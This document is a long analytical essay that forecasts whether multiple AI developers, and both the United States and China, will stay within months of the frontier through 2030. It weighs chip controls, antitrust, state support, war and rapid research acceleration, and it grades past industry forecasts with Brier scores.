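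If American developers kept building but held each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. The true gap might therefore stay the same or even widen, although the public gap could shrink for a while because the American models would appear later. Limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the American lead more, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect them to eliminate it.

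That conclusion depends on how much Chinese developers gain by following American ones. The article starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. On past trends, this should give the Americans a lead of around 13 months. Distillation recovers about half of that lead, though there is little evidence for this figure. If more of the Chinese developers' progress comes from their own engineering than the article assumes, an American slowdown would slow them less.

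### Export controls and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The Commerce Department tightened the rules on these rentals in late 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* links the change to a scandal involving Nvidia and the data-centre company Megaspeed, and says the region now has more computing capacity than it can use.

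ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. A ratio of 16 to 1 is four doublings, so if together they account for 13 months, each doubling accounts for a little over three. Halving the compute available to Chinese developers would therefore lengthen an average lag of seven months to about ten. Losing a third of it would lengthen the lag to about nine months, the figure Tom's Hardware gives for the combined effect of chip controls and the crackdown on distillation. If drafting stopped completely as well, the lag would be well over a year.

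Nine months sounds safely below the two-country test's limit of twelve, but the lag varies a good deal with the timing of releases. Epoch AI's historical range of four to 14 months suggests a standard deviation of perhaps two and a half. If the lag on each check date follows a normal distribution, the chances of failure are:

| Average lag | Fails a given check | Fails at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
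| 7 months | 2% | 9% |
| 9 months | 12% | 39% |
| 11 months | 34% | 82% |

The last column assumes that each year is independent, but bad years tend to come together, which makes at least one failure somewhat less likely. The overall risk is around 20%, given a 50% chance that the average stays near seven months, a 40% chance that it is about nine and a 10% chance that it is 11 or more. This partly overlaps with the 16% risk estimated for faster research, because a chip shortage contributes to both.

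American policy could still move either way. Amodei backed three bills on chip controls in his November essay, and Mowshowitz also supports them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Enforcement may matter more than new laws, because the rental trade developed while the original controls were already in force.

China is responding by building its own chips, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's. These are much weaker than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at two petaflops in a low-precision number format, while Nvidia's Rubin reaches 50 when running models. Rubin's advantage is smaller, about fivefold, in memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model can answer. China can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if its factories can produce enough.

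Export controls hardly affect competition among the leading American developers, but they make Moonshot a less reliable substitute if OpenAI or Google falls behind.

### What antitrust law can protect

Antitrust law is a strong obstacle to an open merger between two leaders. Under guidelines that American agencies issued in 2023, a merger is presumed harmful if it leaves the Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. Combining firms with market shares of a and b per cent raises the index by 2ab, so a merger of two developers with 40% each would raise it by 3,200 points.

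Hiring-and-licensing deals such as Amazon's with Adept can get around merger review, and a later investigation can't easily restore a competitor whose researchers have left. Fortune (2024) reported that the Federal Trade Commission was examining the Adept deal, but by then what remained of Adept had already stopped developing models.

One argument for acting earlier is security. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that competition among developers makes the country more resilient to economic disruption and technological surprises. If every government agency relied on one company's model, any flaw in it would affect them all.

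American antitrust law doesn't forbid a company from winning with a better product, and it doesn't provide money to a failing one. It therefore does little about the two largest risks to the three-developer test, which are lack of money and one developer getting far ahead in research. An antitrust exemption for talks between developers could help preserve several rivals if it covered only safety. If it let them agree on how fast to release products, the number of companies would stay the same, but they would stop competing on speed.

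### State support in China and elsewhere

Beijing shows no sign of giving up. In 2024 it set up a 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) chip fund. It also reacted angrily to Amodei's September essay. The state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A government that regards foreign calls for restraint as containment has a strong reason to keep its own developers in business.

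If chips became very scarce, China might concentrate them in one or two companies, which would leave fewer Chinese developers but could make the best one stronger. By ChinaTalk's arithmetic, pooling the chips of two equal developers would shorten the lag by about three months, which could help pass the two-country test.

Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that AI may become more multipolar as governments try to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers. It points to rising defence budgets and growing industries in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine. Defence spending can help build a technology industry, as military contracts did in Silicon Valley.

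Chatham House distinguishes the race to the frontier from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. Smaller countries are better placed in the last two, particularly if a fall in AI investment shifts attention to cheap open models. Military software and local language models can be useful even if they are a year behind the leaders, so this kind of multipolarity could grow even if all three tests fail. To take China's place as a country within twelve months of the frontier, a third country would have to spend on the scale of Anthropic or OpenAI, and none has come close to spending that much.

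Public money may help the existing leaders more than newcomers. Chatham House expects governments to face pressure to prevent the AI market from collapsing, for strategic reasons, and The American Conservative warns that military suppliers could become "too big to fail". A bailout after a crash would be unfair to newcomers, but it would make the three-developer test easier to pass.

### War between the United States and China

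A war over Taiwan would threaten the factories that make almost all of the most advanced AI chips. American developers would struggle to expand, and the U.S. government might decide who got the remaining supply. If it gave priority to one developer that supplies the military, a close commercial rivalry could end within months.

Even equal treatment of developers could make a test fail, as in a shared slowdown. Chinese developers would probably lose foreign chips and access to American models, but they would still have domestic factories and every open-weight model already published. Wartime secrecy would make all these comparisons less reliable. The 4% chance of a conflict this serious by the end of 2030 is a guess. The table assumes that such a conflict would make the three-developer and two-country tests fail about half the time, and the two-developer test a quarter of the time.

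### A treaty that limits the frontier

Amodei's proposals for China have four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The higher levels are hard to verify. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, compares this problem with verifying nuclear treaties. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because other countries couldn't reliably detect them, and later agreements limited missiles that satellites could count. But a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

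The article also describes a game-theory model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. The laggard stops sprinting if it starts to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not if its chip supply is reduced. If that is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing may do more to bring about a treaty than export controls. Washington and Beijing both oppose a slowdown, so the chance of a binding limit on frontier training by the end of 2030 is perhaps 3%.

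The effect of government limits on AI development would depend on what they restricted. A cap on capability would let followers catch up with the leaders and then hold everyone at that level, making all three tests easier to pass. A law in one country alone could have a similar effect. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports Casar's renewed call for it. Under such a ban, American developers would have to stop at a level that Chinese developers could eventually reach or pass. A cap on the speed of progress would instead lengthen every follower's lag in months. Rivalry would suffer most if governments allowed only a joint international laboratory to train frontier models, because that would leave a single developer.

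## How earlier forecasts of this kind turned out

Many of the probabilities so far, such as 4% for a merged national project and 40% for rapid acceleration, are judgements. People have made similar judgements about the structure of the AI industry for years, and some can now be checked because their deadlines have passed. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

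### How many developers, and where

Metaculus forecasters gave an 83% chance that China would have a frontier developer before 2026. The question, which dschwarz and will_aldred opened in May 2023, resolved yes a year later, giving a Brier score of 0.03. Forecasters did about as well on *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023). They put the chance of a yes at 85%, and the question resolved yes after four months, giving a Brier score of 0.02.

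These two successes are nearly one counted twice, because a frontier developer in China would have settled both questions. Both questions also set a low bar. The one about non-democracies resolved on 6 September 2023, probably because Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B that day, and few people would now call that institute a frontier developer. The forecasters correctly predicted that more organisations would train very large models, but that is different from predicting that those organisations would stay close to the leader.

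Outsiders can't confidently grade the question from dschwarz and colleagues about the number of frontier developers at the end of 2025, because the count depends on training compute, which is often secret. The median forecast stayed between 5.5 and 6.1 while the number of forecasters grew from 32 to 67, and shortly before the deadline the middle half of the forecasts ran from 4.6 to 8.1. Counting developers within six months of the best model instead gives three, well below that range. The same method gave six a year earlier, which exactly matched the median.

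Forecasters also correctly expected that frontier developers would not jointly commit to limiting their AI's capabilities. Shortly before the end of 2025, Metaculus put the chance that three of them would do so at 0.5%. Manifold traders had given a copy of the question 2%. The Metaculus question resolved no.

### Two opposite stories about open models

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI." A moat is Warren Buffett's term for a lasting competitive advantage (Fortune, 2023). Sernau thought Google was losing its edge to open models such as Meta's LLaMA, which had leaked a few weeks earlier. Patel and Ahmad (2023) made the memo public in May, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and said they disagreed with it. Many readers found it persuasive. The programmer Willison (2023),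 in *Leaked Google document*, called it the most interesting piece he had read about language models in a while, and thought the analysis would hold up even if the document were fake.

Three and a half years later, closed models still lead, so the memo's forecast that open models would outcompete Google and OpenAI has been wrong so far. The memo appeared only weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, which stayed in first place for almost a year until Anthropic, whose models are also closed, passed it. Sernau gave no date or probability, so his supporters can still say the forecast will come true later. He was right that open models would become good and cheap enough to take a lot of business, and a Metaculus question by RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) on frontier open-source AI resolved yes for the start of 2025, after a no for 2024.

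Thirteen months after the memo leaked, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting the opposite. He expected open models to fade as the leading American companies kept their algorithms secret. A 2026 EA Forum scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness*, grades this as his one clear error, because the best Chinese open-weight models were about three to six months behind in mid-2026. A commenter objected that these models were still far from the frontier and that investors plainly believed the leaders had a moat. The scorer partly agreed but kept the grade, and promised to reopen it if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations in a row.

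Aschenbrenner was right if his forecast is read narrowly, as saying that the very best models would stay closed. But that isn't enough to support his case for treating algorithms as state secrets, because if a rival can download a model nearly as good a few months later, secrecy only delays the rival's access to the capability.

Sernau was right that low-cost experimentation by thousands of outsiders would help open models, and Aschenbrenner was right that secrecy and compute would help closed ones. Neither could tell how strong the opposing force would be, and the gap between open and closed models remained a matter of months.

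### A trend line that reached zero

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026 (Dborin, 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*).

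He didn't believe the line. He repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had barely changed, staying at just under five months. Much of the apparent progress came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately.

The date has now passed. On 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a different scale from the same company. The trend line was wrong by about three months and the flat average by less than two. On the ECI, where Kimi K3 is nine months behind, the flat average would have underestimated the gap, and the trend line would have underestimated it by much more.

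The line was also implausible as a long-run forecast because, extended past December 2026, it puts open models further ahead of closed ones every month. The fact that a follower is catching up is no reason to expect it to pass the leader and keep widening the gap.

Trend lines work better for capability itself. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares one-year forecasts of benchmark scores with the results. The median forecast was about right or fairly close on four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, a set of hacking problems called Cybench. Forecasters probably underestimated the Cybench score partly because they ignored the existing trend.

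A lag is harder to extrapolate because it depends on the difference between two fast trends. Suppose leader and follower both improve by about 14 ECI points a year, and a forecaster misjudges the follower's pace by 10%. After a year, the forecast of the follower's score is off by only 1.4 points, but that equals 1.2 months of progress. After four years, the forecast lag is off by almost five months, which is most of the six-month limit.

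Forecasts that followers would match a particular model have been more accurate. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection on LessWrong, includes a forecast that an open model as good as OpenAI's o3 would run on modest hardware by the third quarter of 2025. In the fourth quarter, DeepSeek released a model with a score similar to o3's.

### How far ahead the leader would be

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The scenario put OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind by late 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the authors' own review, put the actual lead among the top American companies at zero to two months.

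The error matters for the three-developer test because the middle of the predicted range is exactly six months. If the scenario had been right, the condition could easily have failed at the end of 2025. It held because Google and Anthropic were both close enough to OpenAI.

In AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain gets ahead by building AI that speeds up AI research. Its authors later found that models helped a lot with coding in 2025 but much less with other research work, and that progress on the measures they had forecast ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. After adjusting for this and for slower growth in compute and staff, they postponed the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence until between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The scenario was therefore wrong about the size of OpenBrain's lead in 2025, but the part that most threatens competition between developers is not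 yet due.

Forecasts of who will lead differ from forecasts of how many developers will compete, because first place can change hands within months while the number of close rivals barely changes. In spring 2025 traders on Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* gave Google 34%, OpenAI 25%, xAI 14% and Anthropic 10%. By December they gave Google 82% and Anthropic 1%. The market relied on a leaderboard of users' votes, but OpenAI was first on the ECI at the end of that year. Eight months later Anthropic led the Intelligence Index.

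Early in 2026, FutureSearch forecast which company would lead AI at the end of the year. It ranked five companies on models, data, compute, talent and research automation. Google had the best average rank, 2.0, ahead of Anthropic at 2.6 and OpenAI at 2.8, but the forecaster chose Anthropic, giving more weight to talent and research automation. The forecast can't be judged until 31 December. It looks good so far, since Anthropic leads the Progress Index and was level with OpenAI on the ECI in late November, but people could easily disagree about which company is "#1 overall in AI, broadly construed".

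### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner also expected the US government to start a formal project by 2027 or 2028 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broad human-level ability. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that superintelligence would become the country's most important national defence project. The deadline for this forecast hasn't passed either.

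The early evidence is against this forecast. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) checked the essay in May 2026 and found that most of its technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true or were on course, but most of its political proposals had made no progress. The companies hadn't merged voluntarily, Congress hadn't provided trillions, and the government hadn't used its emergency production powers for such a project. The June order against Anthropic showed that Washington was willing to intervene, but controlling when companies release models is a much more limited step than running the companies. Manifold traders once gave a 43% chance that the US or Britain would nationalise at least one frontier developer by 2035, which is a weaker claim than the essay's and has a much later deadline.

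Another of Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts has passed its deadline and still can't be graded. In June 2024 he wrote that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. In the comments on *How did Leopold do* (Harris, 2026), one reader saw no sign of a state-sponsored theft and suggested that distillation was cheaper. Another doubted that the public would have evidence of espionage by now. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says that old forecasts are often hard to grade because their wording is vague or because the information needed to settle them may never become public.

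Harris and the EA Forum scorecard agree on the main points, but both relied heavily on Anthropic's model Claude for the grading, so their verdicts are less independent than they look.

### Eight years of scored predictions

The longest record comes from an annual industry survey. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 graded predictions since 2018, each with a deadline of about a year. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Most of the predictions are about products or research, but several concern who would survive, merge or lead. The grades below come from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

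| Made in | Prediction for the following year | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | American and Chinese companies spend over $5 billion on European machine-learning companies | Miss |
| 2020 | Nvidia doesn't complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm | Hit |
| 2021 | A large company buys one of five named AI-chip start-ups | Miss |
| 2021 | Anthropic becomes a third centre of AGI research | Miss |
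| 2021 | A well-funded AGI company starts up with a focus on one sector | Hit |
| 2022 | A well-known AI-chip start-up closes or sells for under half its last valuation | Miss |
| 2024 | Competitors make no real dent in Nvidia's position | Hit |
| 2025 | A Chinese developer overtakes the Americans on a major leaderboard | Hit |

All three predictions of takeovers or failures were wrong, while the two predictions of no change, both about Nvidia, were right. Some of the failed predictions were only early, since Anthropic later became a leading developer and SoftBank bought Graphcore, one of the five chip start-ups, in 2024. The survey's own analysis also attributes the misses more to timing than to direction. Timing still matters in a test with annual checks, where a forecast of consolidation that comes true in 2032 counts as wrong.

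The start-up Adept fulfilled the 2021 prediction about a new company, but Amazon hired much of Adept's staff in 2024. Correctly predicting that a start-up will emerge is therefore little evidence that it will last.

The grade for the prediction about a Chinese developer is generous. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached first place on a web development leaderboard in July 2026, but State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had earlier required a lead in broad capability and ruled out a win on a narrow task. By that standard the prediction missed. Counting it as a miss lowers the overall hit rate only from 48% to 46%, but it shows how much room forecasters have for judgement when they grade themselves.

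Counting half credit, predictions about geopolitics and investment scored only 38%, compared with 75% for industry. The geopolitics and investment categories had four predictions each, so one different result would have changed a category's score by up to 25 points.

### What "no change" would have scored

It's easy to mock failed forecasts, so a fairer comparison is with a lazy forecaster who always expects the present situation to continue.

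| Forecast | Was it right? | Was "no change" right? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer in China before 2026 | Yes | No |
| Frontier developer in a non-democracy before 2026 | Yes | No |
| No joint commitment to limit capabilities before 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Open models outcompete Google and OpenAI | No, so far | Yes |
| Open models fade | No | Yes |
| Leader three to nine months ahead in late 2025 | No | Yes |
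| Open-weight lag reaches zero on 3 December 2026 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic leads at the end of 2026 | Due 31 December | |
| US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due | |

Predicting "no change" every time would have been right in five of the seven rows, and the actual forecasts were right in three. But three of the rows are about the gap between open and closed models, and the first two are almost the same question. If each group counts as one case, four cases remain, and "no change" is right in three and the forecasts in two. A difference of one case is very weak evidence that "no change" predicts better, and the 95% interval around three out of four runs from 19% to 99%.

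A forecast of "no change" was wrong in one case, when new developers reached the compute frontier. They did so by repeating what others had already shown to be possible, with money and chips they could obtain. The changes that didn't happen would have required a follower to overtake everyone, or a leader to pull far ahead of competitors with similar resources.

### Great powers and nuclear weapons

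At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There were four at the time. By the end of the 1970s six countries had tested a nuclear explosive, and Israel probably had weapons without admitting it. Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons failed, and in 1968 governments signed a treaty to prevent it. His warning may have helped to prevent the outcome he feared, so it would be unfair to count it as a simple error. Forecasts that AI companies will merge or pull away from their rivals could also turn out wrong because regulators act on them.

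In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz suggested that Japan, China and either Germany or a west European state might become great powers within 10 to 20 years. His theory was that countries with the means to become great powers normally choose to do so, and he expected both Japan and Germany to feel pressure to acquire nuclear weapons. Twenty years later China had risen, but neither Japan nor Germany had acquired nuclear weapons or tried to become a great power. Waltz also thought NATO would not last many more years, but it grew from 16 members then to 32 by 2024.

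Waltz was better at judging what countries could do than what they would choose to do. AI forecasts can fail in the same way, because a company with enough money and chips to reach the frontier may prefer to rent out its data centres.

In November 2008 the US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for the American intelligence agencies, forecast in *Global Trends 2025* that the global system would be multipolar by 2025, with the United States still the strongest country but less dominant. Whether that came true depends on the definition of multipolarity. Scholars who count the countries able to rival the United States still find at most one, while those who look at how freely middle powers act conclude that the system is multipolar. A more precise forecast in the same document, that China would have the world's second-largest economy by 2025, came true in 2010,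 15 years earlier than forecast.

### Forecasts over five and 25 years

Kennedy, Waltz and the intelligence council are memorable examples, and someone with a different argument could choose others. The commentary *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* praises a study led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock for avoiding this kind of cherry-picking. In that study, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored every usable answer from two old surveys. The surveys asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions.

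| Event | How often it happened | Brier score of "no change" | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear power within 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear power within 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border change within 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border change within 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, people's forecasts clearly beat a prediction of "no change". They also beat a forecast that used each event's true frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. Over five years, roughly the horizon of the three tests, the result depended on how rare the change was. Experts on nuclear proliferation only matched "no change", and non-experts did slightly worse. For border changes, which were five times as common, both groups did better.

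Expert knowledge helped people forecast the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. When non-experts thought a new nuclear power more likely than not, they were wrong 45% of the time, against 23% for experts. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the experts may have needed to ask only whether a country had an active weapons programme, whether it feared for its survival, and whether allies could reassure it or pressure could stop it. Over 25 years, experts and non-experts together overestimated proliferation by six percentage points and underestimated border changes by about three, so the study doesn't show that people always overestimate the chance of dramatic change.

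It does show a common mistake with cumulative risk. A 10% risk every five years compounds to 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their long-range forecasts by less than compounding implies. The same mistake would lead someone to underestimate the four-year risk from an annual hazard of 8%.

Averaging people's forecasts also helped. The average beat most individuals at every horizon, and averaging helped most over 25 years, where random errors were probably largest.

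These results carry over to AI only in part. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. The two-country condition is a little like that, because it held at all three year-ends since 2023 and holds now. But the number of developers within six months of the leader went from one to six to three in two years. The study also had few forecasters, who spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero.

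### How much weight the record can bear

None of the settled AI forecasts extended as far ahead as the end of 2030. The longest with a fixed deadline covered 32 months, and most covered about a year. Predictions of "no change" did well, but AI was only beginning to speed up AI research at the time, and that speedup is the most plausible way one developer could end up alone at the frontier.

The record therefore gives little reason to lower the 8% starting hazard for the three-developer test. It gives more reason to distrust very high probabilities for one particular outcome, such as a national project or an open-model takeover, when the forecast rests mainly on a persuasive story. Aschenbrenner and Sernau each told such a story and left out the force that the other described.

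A good record also doesn't show that someone has judged a rare disaster correctly. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave nuclear war a 5% chance over the next ten years, while the non-experts gave it 13%. No nuclear war happened, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had happened by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score for nuclear war of 0.85 compared with the non-experts' 0.73.

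## Combining the evidence into a probability

The evidence so far gives about a 60% chance of passing the three-developer test, 84% for the two-developer test and 66% for the two-country test. These are original calculations, not published forecasts, and several inputs are judgements. Any future that passes the three-developer test also passes the two-developer test, so the estimates imply a 24% chance that the lowest year-end number of close rivals is two, and a 16% chance that it is one.

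### The three-developer test

The calculation starts from the 8% annual hazard derived from other industries. That figure already includes the risks of running out of money and of falling behind for ordinary reasons, such as a disappointing model or a badly timed release. If the first has a 10% chance of happening over four years and the second 20%, the chance of avoiding both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, which matches a hazard of 8% a year. The risks from research feedback and government action are additional to the 8%.

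| Route | Low | Central | High | Reason for the central figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of money, or a merger | 1% | 2.6% | 4% | OpenAI is losing over $10 billion a quarter, but Meta or xAI might replace it |
| Ordinary slippage | 3% | 5.4% | 9% | What remains of the 8% base rate |
| One developer pulling away through research feedback | 0.8% | 2.6% | 8.5% | The three leaders have similar compute and all use AI in research |
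| Government action | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.4% | Washington has intervened, but only briefly |
| All routes, per year | 6.0% | 12.6% | 24.4% | |
| Chance of surviving four years | 78% | 58% | 33% | |

The chance of surviving all the routes is the product of the chances of surviving each one. In the central column, that is 0.974 × 0.946 × 0.974 × 0.974 = 0.874 for one year and 0.874⁴, or 58%, for four years.

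The 10% four-year risk in the research-feedback row is the 40% chance of rapid acceleration multiplied by the 25% chance that, if it happens, fewer than three developers stay within six months. The low figure is 25% times 12.5%, and the high figure is 60% times 50%. For government action, the low and high figures are half and double the central four-year risk.

The four years begin after this year's check. The chance of passing that check is about 95% rather than 100% because some doubt remains about Google's score.

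### The other two tests

For the two-developer test, the hazard estimated from other industries was about 2% a year when the sample included PC operating systems. The first two rows below add up to that figure.

| Route | Low | Central | High | Reason for the central figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of money, or a merger | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% | Two of the three leaders would have to drop out |
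| Ordinary slippage | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4% | OpenAI was briefly alone in autumn 2025 |
| Research feedback | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4.8% | 40% × 15% = 6% over four years |
| Government action | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.6% | Most interventions would leave two separate developers |
| All routes, per year | 1.8% | 4.7% | 12.3% | |
| Chance of surviving four years | 93% | 82% | 59% | |

OpenAI was alone at the frontier for 33 days, about 5% of the period since the end of 2024. If such spells keep taking up the same share of time, each check has about a 5% chance of falling in one, slightly above the high estimate for slippage. The central estimate is lower because Anthropic only just missed the limit that autumn and has since become much stronger.

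The natural base rate for the two-country test is how far Chinese models have lagged behind American ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag at seven months, which implies about a 9% chance of failing at least one of four checks. Chip controls raise that to 20%. The table has no row for lack of money because Beijing supports Chinese developers and only one of them has to keep up.

| Route | Low | Central | High | Reason for the central figure |
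|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual lag plus chip controls | 2.3% | 5.4% | 11.6% | The average lag probably stays between seven and nine months |
| Research feedback | 1.3% | 4.3% | 15.1% | 40% × 40% = 16% over four years |
| Other government action, including war | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.1% | A merged American project, a slowdown and a war are each unlikely |
| All routes, per year | 4.3% | 10.8% | 27.3% | |
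| Chance of surviving four years | 84% | 63% | 28% | |

Both of these tests are almost certain to be passed this month.

### How the routes affect one another

The routes aren't independent, as multiplying their probabilities assumes. For example, a stock-market crash could lead to a government takeover. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories if they fail financially. One crash would then remove two separately controlled developers, and the tables would count that crash twice, under both money and government.

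Governments can also cause a developer to fall behind technically. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how this could have happened to Anthropic after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk in March. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with the company. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon and Microsoft to stop supplying Anthropic with computing power, and Anthropic couldn't have stayed at the frontier without them. Anthropic read the law much more narrowly, and investors apparently agreed. A market tracking Anthropic's expected value at its IPO fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, so they had good reason to lobby for it.

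A research lead could also provoke governments. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a country's rivals might take or threaten pre-emptive action if they expected it to turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

When bad events tend to happen together, there are more futures in which several occur and more in which none does. Overlap therefore raises the chance of passing. The four routes in the three-developer table have four-year risks of 10%, 20%, 10% and 10%:

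| How the routes relate | Chance of surviving four years |
|---|---|
| No two ever occur in the same future | 50% |
| Independent | 58% |
| The smaller risks occur only in futures where the largest does | 80% |

Assuming independence therefore gives results much closer to the worst case than to the best. Some pairs of events tend to exclude each other. A funding crash would slow chip purchases and make rapid acceleration less likely, while rapid acceleration would probably bring in enough revenue to keep OpenAI solvent. But the positive links look stronger, so the final estimates are a fifth of the way from independence towards complete overlap. This adds about four percentage points to the three-developer estimate, two to the two-developer estimate and three to the two-country estimate.

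One kind of correlation lowers the estimate instead. The estimate of financial risk uses an even chance that another company replaces OpenAI, but a crash bad enough to make OpenAI fail would also hurt xAI and might lead Meta to spend less. If the chance of a replacement were one in four, the three-developer figure would fall by about three percentage points.

| Test | Routes independent | After allowing for overlap | After this month's check |
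|---|---|---|---|
| Three-developer | 58% | 63% | 60% |
| Two-developer | 82% | 85% | 84% |
| Two-country | 63% | 67% | 66% |

The years aren't independent of one another either, because the true hazard is unknown and will probably persist from year to year. A forecaster should therefore average the chances of survival rather than the hazards. With weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter on the low, central and high columns, the average three-developer survival chance is 57%. Averaging the hazards first gives 55%.

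These figures are also the chances of passing every check. If a broken rivalry has a 30% chance of recovering in any year, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that three developers are close on 31 December 2030 is about 73%.

### Which input matters most

Research feedback affects all three results more than any other input does. Changing it from low to high, with everything else at its central value, cuts the three-developer figure from 63% to 45%. Ordinary slippage moves that figure from 65% to 50%, government action from 61% to 52%, and money from 62% to 55%. For the two-country test, research feedback moves the result from 71% to 39%.

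Two forecasters can agree on every other input and still differ a lot on this one. In the next table, one gives rapid acceleration a 70% chance and the other gives it 25%. In the first two rows, they agree on how likely followers are to fall behind if it happens. In the last two, the forecaster at 70% doubles that chance and the one at 25% halves it. The figures assume the routes are independent and leave out this month's check.

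| Forecaster | Three-developer | Two-developer | Two-country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 53% | 78% | 54% |
| Slow | 61% | 84% | 68% |
| Fast, and expects research secrets to hold | 42% | 69% | 33% |
| Slow, and expects ideas to leak | 63% | 86% | 71% |

Most of the 21-point difference between the last two rows comes from whether followers can copy what the leader does. The forecasters' disagreement about acceleration accounts for only eight points on the three-developer test, though I expected it to matter most.

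Published forecasts mostly address the chance of rapid acceleration. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. At a constant monthly risk, the chance would reach roughly 50% by the end of 2030, so the 65% used in the central estimate assumes that the risk rises in the later years. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, which is a less advanced capability than automating research.

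Chan and colleagues give a reason to raise the probability. They cite estimates of r, the returns to research effort, of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But they call the evidence on compute mixed, and a training run can still take three months or more. A 40% chance of rapid acceleration seems defensible on this evidence, though a forecaster could reasonably move it by 15 percentage points either way.

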